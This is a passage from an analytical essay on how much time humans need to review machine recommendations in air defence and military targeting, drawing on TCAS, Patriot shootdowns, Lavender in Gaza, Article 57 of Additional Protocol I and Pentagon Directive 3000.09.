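> chance the order is right × harm of ignoring a right order > chance it is wrong × harm of obeying a wrong order

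In more than two thirds of European cases, the aircraft have not broken the normal separation limits when the order appears, so many orders look unnecessary to pilots and controllers. But a needless climb usually does little harm. If it does one ten-thousandth of the harm of a collision, pilots should obey even if only one order in 5,000 prevents a collision.

The same calculation gives a very different answer for a missile crew. If shooting down a friendly jet is as bad as letting a missile hit the battery, the crew should fire without checking only if the machine is right more than half the time in that kind of case. If they have time to check, they need a stronger reason to fire without checking.

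### Where TCAS differs from a weapon

TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is not working, so it gives no order and provides no protection. Patriot, however, treated the Tornado's lack of a transponder signal as a further sign of an enemy missile, which contributed to the attack.

TCAS also works because other pilots want it to find them. When fighter pilots need to approach an airliner covertly, EUROCONTROL advises them to turn off all their civil transponder signals, which prevents any warning. An enemy can do the same or send false signals.

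The civil system also has a much better record to learn from. EUROCONTROL cites a study in which TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision to 4.9% of what it would be without the system. That figure comes from models rather than real traffic, but airlines can also record every order and compare it with what the pilots did. By comparison, Patriot's crews had 11 engagements in 2003.

That record shows that pilots often don't obey. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined radar recordings covering nine million flight hours in core European airspace. Their summary of the study, *What's Going On Up There?*, reports that pilots followed only 38% of orders and either did not follow another 58% or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, IFATCA's reminder to pilots and controllers, puts the share that went the opposite way at 34%. Compliance was markedly better twelve seconds after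 the order, but pilots were still flying almost a third of orders incorrectly.

These figures are surprisingly poor for a system that depends on pilots obeying it. FlightGlobal reports that EUROCONTROL admitted the study was "not well placed" to determine how much danger resulted. According to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, the researchers did not look into the pilots' reasons either.

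Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that changes to the traffic display had no significant effect on pilots' compliance with TCAS orders, while a training programme was effective. This is indirect evidence about explanations, because a changed display is not the same as a written reason, but it suggests that explaining TCAS in a classroom is more useful than explaining each order in the air.

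On many newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the TCAS manoeuvre while the pilots watch and take over if necessary, which moves TCAS from approval mode to veto mode.

### Reasons before and after the decision

Pilots using TCAS can manage without its reasons in flight partly because engineers examine those reasons on the ground. A fault on parallel approaches, where two aircraft deliberately fly side by side towards neighbouring runways, illustrates this.

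TCAS II, the established version, estimates the time to a collision from the distance to the other aircraft and how quickly that distance is shrinking. If two aircraft are going to pass with some space between them, the distance shrinks more and more slowly, so the estimated time can rise even while they are still converging. The designers worried that a late turn would leave no time for a useful order, so they stopped the estimate from rising when the aircraft were close. On parallel approaches, this limit occasionally triggers an unnecessary order.

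Flight recordings and simulated encounters revealed the cause. ACAS Xa, a newer design, does not use the fixed estimate. In European validation tests it produced about 60% fewer orders overall than TCAS II, although the two systems also differ in other ways. Designers can use this explanation to see what to change, though it would not have helped a pilot who was about to land.

Testers of an air-defence program can use rationales in the same way before anyone relies on the program. Suppose they replay 10,000 recorded flights by friendly aircraft, and the program labels 40 of them as missiles. Reading each rationale and checking it against the recording takes five minutes, or three hours and 20 minutes for all 40. If 36 of the rationales list a missing IFF reply, the testers have found a weakness that an operator could not have seen in a single engagement. Developers then have to correct the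 weakness, which Patriot's developers did not fully do before 2003.

Explanations are also useful in training. Hawley wants trainees to work through "tough cases" that deepen their understanding of the system, because operators need to know how its logic leads to its actions before they can judge when to intervene. An instructor can stop a simulator when a missile symbol appears and spend half an hour explaining why the software assigned it. Operators who have learned how a system fails will need shorter explanations later. DAIS's *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, from a British and American military research programme, recommends live explanations of sensor data at least while operators are getting to know new equipment.

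A commander can use the same knowledge to decide in advance what the machine may do without asking. These rules are invented, but they respond to the accidents of 2003:

| Classification | What it depends on | Rule set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile, tracked by two radars | A speed and path that no aircraft can match | Fire automatically |
| Ballistic missile, tracked by one radar | The same, but interference can create a false track | Fire only with consent |
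| Anti-radiation missile | Course, descent and a missing IFF reply, all of which a returning jet can share | Ask the neighbouring battery about returning aircraft, then fire only with consent |

The operator then only has to recognise which row applies. The commander has weighed the reasons beforehand, with hours to do so and the test results available.

Such rules leave less time to defend against a real missile, because every demand for consent takes seconds. Commanders can also withdraw too much authority. Hawley reported in 2017 that Patriot units still needed the Air Force's permission to fire, as they had since the second shootdown, even though a ballistic missile may arrive before they can get it.

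None of this would have saved the Tornado once the symbol was on the screen. The sceptic is right that an explanation can catch a mistake in the current engagement only if somebody checks it before acting. But designers and commanders can also use explanations to prevent the same mistake in later engagements, and they have months to do so.

Investigators need the recorded inputs and settings as well as the written rationale, because a language model may not have reached its answer for the reasons it gives. In the German Aerospace Center's 2025 paper on interceptors, for instance, the sample rationale does not seem to match the sample answer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's page on a project funded by the US Air Force, warns that current explanation techniques "tend to be untrustworthy".

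### What a trained operator can use in a second

The second premise, that checking takes a minimum amount of time, is true of anyone who doesn't already know what is happening. ARI cites studies of drivers who had to take over from an automated car. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and extra time helped up to about seven seconds. A weapons operator who has to understand an unfamiliar screen probably needs at least as long.

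Operators who already understand the situation may need only one new fact. An average reader takes less than a second to read "IFF NOT WORKING". An officer who learned in training what such a fault means would know immediately that a missing reply from an aircraft no longer suggests an enemy. This is not full scrutiny, because the officer has no time to confirm the fault.

A cue like this helps only if it concerns something the decision depends on, the operator has learned a response to it, and it is uncommon, because crews stop noticing a warning that is always on. The cue can also be wrong. If the IFF is in fact working and the approaching object is a missile, an officer who discounts the lack of a reply may wait too long.

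*Achieving Useful AI Explanations in a High-Tempo Complex Environment* treats the form of an explanation as a choice to make for each user and task, based on the time available, the user's skill, their access to the underlying data, and their device. By this reasoning, an analyst with a full screen and five minutes might get a list of evidence, while an air-defence officer with eight seconds gets one warning.

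The evidence that single cues work under pressure is limited. In Rastogi's experiment, showing the word "low" beside doubtful predictions seemed to help a little, but the volunteers had not practised a response to it.

The early warning from TCAS is a better model, because it comes before the decision. The "Traffic, traffic" alert typically sounds five to 13 seconds before the order. Pilots can use that time to find the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre, and they don't have to judge the order when it comes. An air-defence display could similarly warn "IFF UNRELIABLE" as soon as the fault appears, long before any track turns red.

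No cue can help with the fastest weapons. ARI mentions Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds. A crew can decide when to switch the system on and where infantry should stand, but nobody can take part in each decision to fire. For Trophy, the sceptic's second and third premises hold, and explanations are useful only if people examine them before or after the action.

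### Who speeds up the conveyor belt

Hill and Gerras illustrate their argument with a scene from the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap chocolates passing on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they fall behind and start hiding chocolates in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got through and calls for the belt to run a little faster.

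Hill and Gerras use the scene of chocolates on a conveyor belt to show how people behave when a machine is too fast for them. The scene also shows a deadline that the supervisor imposed, though no outside threat required it. She could have slowed the belt, but she sped it up because she saw only the output.

The real case in their essay has the same feature. They quote an Israeli officer who used Lavender and said that "the targets never end", with another 36,000 waiting. Commanders could have shortened that queue or allowed more time for it, so the case is weak evidence that the enemy will force people to decide at machine speed.

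Hill and Gerras have a better case on large numbers of sensors and drones. If an enemy sends 200 drones at once, the defenders cannot ask for a slower pace, and each delay leaves the next recommendation more out of date. They could also reply that commanders cannot freely choose their pace in a war, because a side that attacks slowly gives its opponent time to recover. Viteznik accepts part of this point, writing that a five-second minimum would put the United States at a disadvantage if China or Russia used systems without one.

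How convincing this is depends on the target. Five seconds may decide the outcome against an incoming drone, but they make almost no difference to an attack on a building that has been on file for years. Even when an enemy sets a demanding pace for part of a war, not every headquarters necessarily has to match it.

### When a short rationale makes things worse

A sceptic could go further and argue that a short, fluent rationale does harm. An operator with time to read it but not to check it would become more confident and accept a recommendation they might have doubted if shown only a symbol. The invented Patriot rationale for firing on the Tornado would be dangerous in this way, because nearly every statement in it was true.

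The novices in Rajhans's study and the workers in Haduong and Smith's both showed signs of trusting written reasons too much. Slides on the National Academies' website, from a presentation about AI for Air Force crews, include the relevant distinction that "persuasion/justification is not understanding".

But fuller reasons also made people more accurate overall in Haduong and Smith's experiment and in Tatasciore and Loft's, so reasons are not always harmful. The stronger claim is about trained crews with a few seconds to read a persuasive sentence, and none of these experiments tested that case.

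A rationale can also be harmful in one job and useful in another while having the same effect on the people who read it. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and a fluent rationale makes operators more willing to accept all of them:

| | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 882 of 980 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
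| Fluent rationale | 931 of 980 (95%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

The rationale leads to 49 more correct actions and three more wrong ones. It is worth having if a wrong action does less than about 16 times as much harm as failing to take a correct one. A security team that can reconnect a server in ten minutes might welcome the rationale, but a warship's crew might not if the three extra mistakes would be shooting down airliners.

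The sceptics are probably right that an operator who cannot check a persuasive argument in the last seconds before a weapon fires gains little from reading it and may become falsely confident. At that point, designers could display only a warning about faulty or missing inputs and keep the full rationale in the record for later review.

### Dividing up 20,000 seconds

An explanation can also help without an operator reading it, by showing where review time should go. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and its staff have 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours) to review them.

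If operators divide the time evenly, each recommendation gets 20 seconds. At that speed they catch 10% of the errors, so they miss 90 of the 100.

Alternatively, software could search the inputs behind all 1,000 rationales for signs of trouble, such as an old image, a missing sensor or conflicting entries in two databases. Suppose it flags 100 recommendations, and 60 of them are wrong. The staff can spend 200 seconds on each flagged item. If they catch 80% of these errors, they find 48, almost five times as many as before, with no extra time or staff.

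The flags do not have to be very accurate for this to work. A random 100 items would contain about ten errors, of which the staff would catch eight. Flagging does better than giving every item equal time once the flagged 100 contain 13 errors. This assumes that 20 seconds of review is nearly useless. If the staff could catch 40% of errors in 20 seconds, giving every item equal time would find 40, and the flagged items would have to contain at least 51 errors to beat it.

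The drawback is that nobody looks at the other 900 recommendations, which still contain 40 errors. This loses little accuracy, because a 20-second look would have caught only about four of those 40. But a commander could no longer claim that a person had examined each recommendation. The remaining errors are also the ones that look routine, as the database entry for the school in Minab would have.

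The headquarters could measure this risk by having staff check ten random unflagged items in each batch instead of ten flagged ones. They would catch four or five fewer errors per batch, but after 30 batches they would have checked 300 unflagged items and found about 11 errors, enough for a rough estimate of how many are getting through.

All this assumes that the 900 go ahead without review. If the headquarters holds back everything that nobody has reviewed, the staff should do the opposite and spend their time on recommendations without flags, which are much more likely to be right. This table compares the three policies, assuming that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation and catch 80% of errors whenever they have 200 seconds:

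| Policy | Errors caught | Wrong actions that go ahead | Correct actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 for 20 seconds each | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| Review the 100 flagged items and let the rest go ahead | 48 | 52 | 900 |
| Review 100 unflagged items and hold the rest | About 4 | About 1 | About 96 |

Holding the unreviewed recommendations prevents nearly all wrong actions, but it also holds back about 800 correct ones, at least until someone has time to review them. When software recommends disconnecting laptops, letting the unreviewed actions go ahead is clearly better because mistakes are easy to reverse. A targeting headquarters with a duty to verify each target cannot let 900 strikes go ahead unreviewed. Without more reviewers or time, it has to accept about 100 strikes instead of 950.

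## Rules that reserve time for human review

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. The article sets no minimum time, so how long a lawful check must take depends on what "feasible" means.

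The duty covers airliners like Flight 655 and schools like the one in Minab, but not the Tornado or the jets that the Gettysburg fired on, because the protocol defines an attack as violence against the adversary. Friendly aircrews depend on their own side's rules, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

More than 170 states, including Britain, have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. They are still bound by customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as law. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) says the duty to verify is probably part of customary law, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. The Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions, and the Israeli military, in its statement on Lavender,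 accepts that analysts must verify each target. The disagreement is mostly about how much checking the duty requires.

### What counts as feasible

The states that drafted the protocol discussed the word "feasible" at length. It is usually read as "practicable or practically possible", considering both humanitarian and military factors. Renato Wolf, a legal scholar in Australia, treats a precaution as feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, which can include delay, extra staff, risk to the army's own troops, and real targets that get away. Few rules of war allow this kind of weighing. For example, an army can't deliberately bomb a civilian building just because obeying the ban would put it at a military disadvantage.

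Wolf treats review time as a military disadvantage, because operators who spend longer on each target process fewer of them. How much time the law requires therefore depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a longer review would halve the number of mistakes in a list of 1,000 targets. It would prevent 100 mistakes if the software is wrong about 20% of targets, but the same extra hours would prevent only five if it is wrong about 1%.

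An army that hasn't measured its software's error rate can't make this comparison, and Wolf treats measuring it as the first precaution to take.

On the first day of the Iran war, spending ten more minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken 20 reviewers a little over eight hours each. That is little extra time for a fixed site like the Minab compound, and a commander would struggle to call the extra check unfeasible.

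Wolf doubts that more time would let an operator retrace how a program like Lavender produced its result. Such programs combine many indirect signs. Press reports about Lavender mention being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. These signs make it more likely that a man belongs to an armed group, but none of them makes him a lawful target. An operator can realistically ask whether the result looks right, or check something the software did not use, as the officers in Gaza did when they listened for a man's voice.

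### When the attacker is short of time by choice

A commander could argue that a longer review was not feasible because the list had thousands of names and the staff could spend only twenty seconds on each.

A possible reply draws on Wolf's argument that the duty applies at every stage where a mistake could put a civilian on the list, including the earlier choice of fast software over a slower method. By the same logic, the duty should apply when commanders decide how long the list will be. If they could reasonably have accepted a shorter list, the shortage of time created by the longer one does not excuse them.

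But a commander can answer that a slower campaign would have let the enemy recover, and Wolf's comparison can include that harm. So a shortage of time that the attacker created is a weak excuse, though not always an invalid one. It is weakest for fixed targets, where waiting does the least harm.

In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that a military can be held to a higher standard when technology makes additional precautions feasible. In their view, a military that speeds up its targeting before it understands the civilian surroundings raises doubts about whether it took any precautions.

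Shoker and Dorsey discuss a Pentagon claim that new tools from its civilian-protection centre, including one built for Maven, cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. At that rate, an hour's check would take less than two minutes, and skipping it would be much harder to defend. Nobody has independently verified the figure. Shoker and Dorsey also worry that the Pentagon will use the saved time to strike faster. The centre shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

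Israel, by contrast, argues that legal assessment should cover the whole targeting process, in which, according to Wolf's summary of its position, people verify targets just as they would without the software. This is a reasonable legal point, because one person's twenty-second check may matter little if another analyst has spent an hour on the same name. The Israeli military hasn't disclosed whether such longer reviews took place.

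Looking at the whole process can also count against an army. During its 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building. A committee reporting to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal later wrote that a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system". In the Minab case, the analysts' notes from 2019 reportedly never reached the main database. If that account is right, the failure began years before anyone was under time pressure.

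Commanders can also give reviewers more time by requiring stronger evidence before a name reaches them. If a higher threshold halves the list, the same staff can spend twice as long on each name, but some real militants will never appear on it. In Wolf's hypothetical example, 99% of people who match every sign are real targets, but half of all real targets don't match every sign.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

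The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for that judgment and does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (Human Rights Watch, 2023). That definition includes weapons in veto mode, which the directive permits.

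Some of the directive's smaller requirements matter more to a hurried operator. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, and must give feedback on the system's status. A display that met this standard would have shown the Patriot battalion's tactical director in 2003 that a launcher brought to "ready" would fire by itself. If a weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, it must stop or get more input from an operator before it continues.

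New autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them, which leaves months for scrutiny. But the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons, such as Patriot in automatic mode, that defend bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that arrive very quickly or in very large numbers.

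The exemption applies only to "materiel" targets, so it excludes choosing people as targets but presumably allows choosing aircraft with people inside. The Department of Defense's older wording covered the defence of manned installations and the use of onboard weapons to defend manned platforms. The 2023 text adds networked defence, in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the base it protects.

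The exemption makes sense because a ship under attack by 50 drones can't wait for 50 approvals. But it also allows the weapons that leave operators the least time in combat to go without prior senior review. These weapons still need testing, training and understandable controls.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to "systems that are not weapon systems". A separate program like Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire on them, probably falls under the second exemption. So of the three kinds of operation in which people now review machine recommendations, only air defence clearly falls under the directive.

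The rules for decision-support software are less binding. A 2021 Pentagon memo lists six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo and "not a department instruction".

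### A directive under revision

At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. One of his examples was an interceptor in space that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before the missile releases decoys, a case where the enemy does set the deadline.

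Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that on 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest known.

The Pentagon may not announce a change promptly. In April it revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to strike, without telling the public. Bloomberg saw the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans now initiate actions and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is close to a move from approval mode to veto mode. It also predicts that AI will raise the tempo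 of operations.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official was describing current practice, while the passage on AI initiating actions is about the future. Neither specifies a minimum time for human review.

### The five-second floor

In a proposal for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Jacqueline Viteznik wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and any resulting engagement. The rule would apply by default to non-urgent lethal decisions about people or platforms, such as ships and vehicles. Defences against incoming munitions would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule when operations required it. The military services could set longer minimums, for instance where many civilians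 live nearby.

The lower limit comes from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. It is probably too short for weapons operators, because a driver can see the road through the windscreen, while an operator who doubts a claim in the machine's rationale has to find the evidence somewhere else.

For the upper limit, Viteznik uses research on identifying friend and foe in combat, in which position updates arriving about ten seconds late made identification significantly worse. She takes this as a sign of the harm waiting can do. But late updates make identification worse because operators are looking at old positions. A screen can keep updating while somebody reviews a recommendation, so this research isn't good evidence against a longer review.

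Five seconds is enough for about 20 words. An operator could read a warning that the IFF has failed, or notice something absurd and press stop, but could not make a radio call. The table applies the rule to cases in which people had to judge a target quickly:

| Case | Time people had or took | Effect of a five-second minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | None, as the captain had 44 times as long |
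| Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | Exempt, as the crew thought a missile was coming |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Almost none once the launcher was ready | Exempt, as Patriot had classified a ballistic missile |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Not public | Exempt, as the crew thought cruise missiles were coming |
| Lavender reviews in Gaza | About 20 seconds each | None, as the reviews already took longer |

Most of the problems come from the exemption, which depends on what the crew or the software believes is approaching. In three of the cases, that belief was wrong. If the system labels a friendly jet as a missile, the exemption removes the time reserved for a human to catch the error.

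The minimum also does little to limit how many targets one person can review. At exactly five seconds each, one person could review 5,000 targets in about seven hours. As ARI describes it, the delay starts with each recommendation, so if 100 arrive together, all 100 waits could end five seconds later. If the rule also required a reviewer to take them one at a time, the 100 reviews would take more than eight minutes.

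The proposal makes more sense for weapons that would otherwise act without a pause. If a future system picked out boats and fired on them within a second, a five-second delay would let a watching officer stop an obviously wrong shot. The delay would be worth having for that reason, but it would be too short for the officer to check the system's rationale.

### Three objections to a fixed delay

One objection to these rules is that a missile may leave operators less than five seconds to act. ARI's exemption for incoming munitions answers this objection, but it also means the rule would not cover most of the shootdowns above. A narrower exemption could apply only to tracks whose speed and path no aircraft can match, as in the invented rules for Patriot. A false track could still meet that test, as one did before the second Patriot shootdown.

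People can also wait out a delay without thinking. In the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, extra time helped people reject wrong advice in one test but hardly helped in the other. All the volunteers had the relevant facts on one screen, so they could examine them while they waited. An operator whose evidence is in another database may spend the five seconds looking at the same recommendation.

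The hardest objection is that an enemy may not wait. Viteznik concedes the disadvantage but answers that American forces already operate with delays from slow or damaged networks. This isn't very reassuring, because the five seconds would add to those delays. Her better answer is that the rule covers only engagements that are not time-critical, where an enemy gains little from the wait. But then it is hard to see why the minimum should be as short as five seconds.

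### Rules about people and paperwork

A headquarters could limit how many targets each reviewer approves. A reviewer limited to 24 approvals in a 12-hour shift could spend up to half an hour on each target. Twenty reviewers could approve no more than 480 targets a day, however many the software produced.

In Gaza, this limit would have given reviewers more time for each name without requiring them to use it. If B. reviewed about 50 names a day, the limit would have cut that number by about half, but B. could have kept spending twenty seconds on each of the 24 names.

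Requiring reviewers to record reasons for each approval would influence what they check. They would write down one source other than the recommendation, with its date. For the Minab compound, "listed in the main database" would not have counted if the recommendation came from the same database. The reviewer would have needed a recent picture or a written statement that there wasn't one, and either might have made the approving officer hesitate. At a minute per entry, 1,000 targets would take 20 reviewers 50 minutes each.

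The weakness is that people can paste in a stock phrase or let a language model write the reason, so commanders would have to check a sample of the entries against the sources.

The Pentagon recently applied a similar idea to refusals. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for fielding anti-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, any rejected request must come with a signed explanation, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memo does not change the rules for using the equipment. But if a targeting headquarters copied it and required written explanations only for refusals, a tired reviewer would have another reason to approve.

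Answer-first review would hide the machine's classification until the operator has given one. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, this added 14 seconds to a decision under time pressure. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute, so they would have had time for it. If they had been asked what a descending, silent aircraft near an allied air base might be, they might have thought of a returning jet before they saw a missile symbol. They might also have answered "missile", since they had trained on generic threats and had no wider picture of the airspace.

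The pause could have helped in either case, since the British Board of Inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado after a delay of unstated length. But if the symbol had been right, the crew would have spent almost a quarter of their time on a guess.

The last option is to give somebody the authority to slow the pace. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Relying on one busy officer to give that order was too slow. A rule that automatically stopped further launches after any report of a friendly aircraft, until someone resolved the report, might have prevented the second launch, though probably with only seconds to spare. The danger is that one mistaken report during a real attack would disarm the ship.

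Slowing down is much easier in a targeting headquarters. A reviewer who falls behind could move the unreviewed fixed sites to the next day's list. On the first day of the Iran war, that delay would have given someone another day to find a newer picture of the Minab compound, if the reviewers had noticed that they needed one.

### The September hearing and Congress

None of these rules is close to becoming American law. On 16 September 2026, five witnesses testified to members of the House of Representatives at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses included Steven Feldstein, who had criticised the pursuit of speed in Iran, and experts from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Oliverio reports that witnesses said a human's approval may not be enough to keep control over decisions made with AI. The commission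 can draw attention to a subject but cannot advance a bill.

The provision in the draft defence bills that would force the Pentagon to hand over its Minab report could matter more, although it would not give any reviewer more time. The report might reveal how long the officers who approved the target looked at it and what was on their screens. Lawmakers would need to know this before setting a minimum review time.
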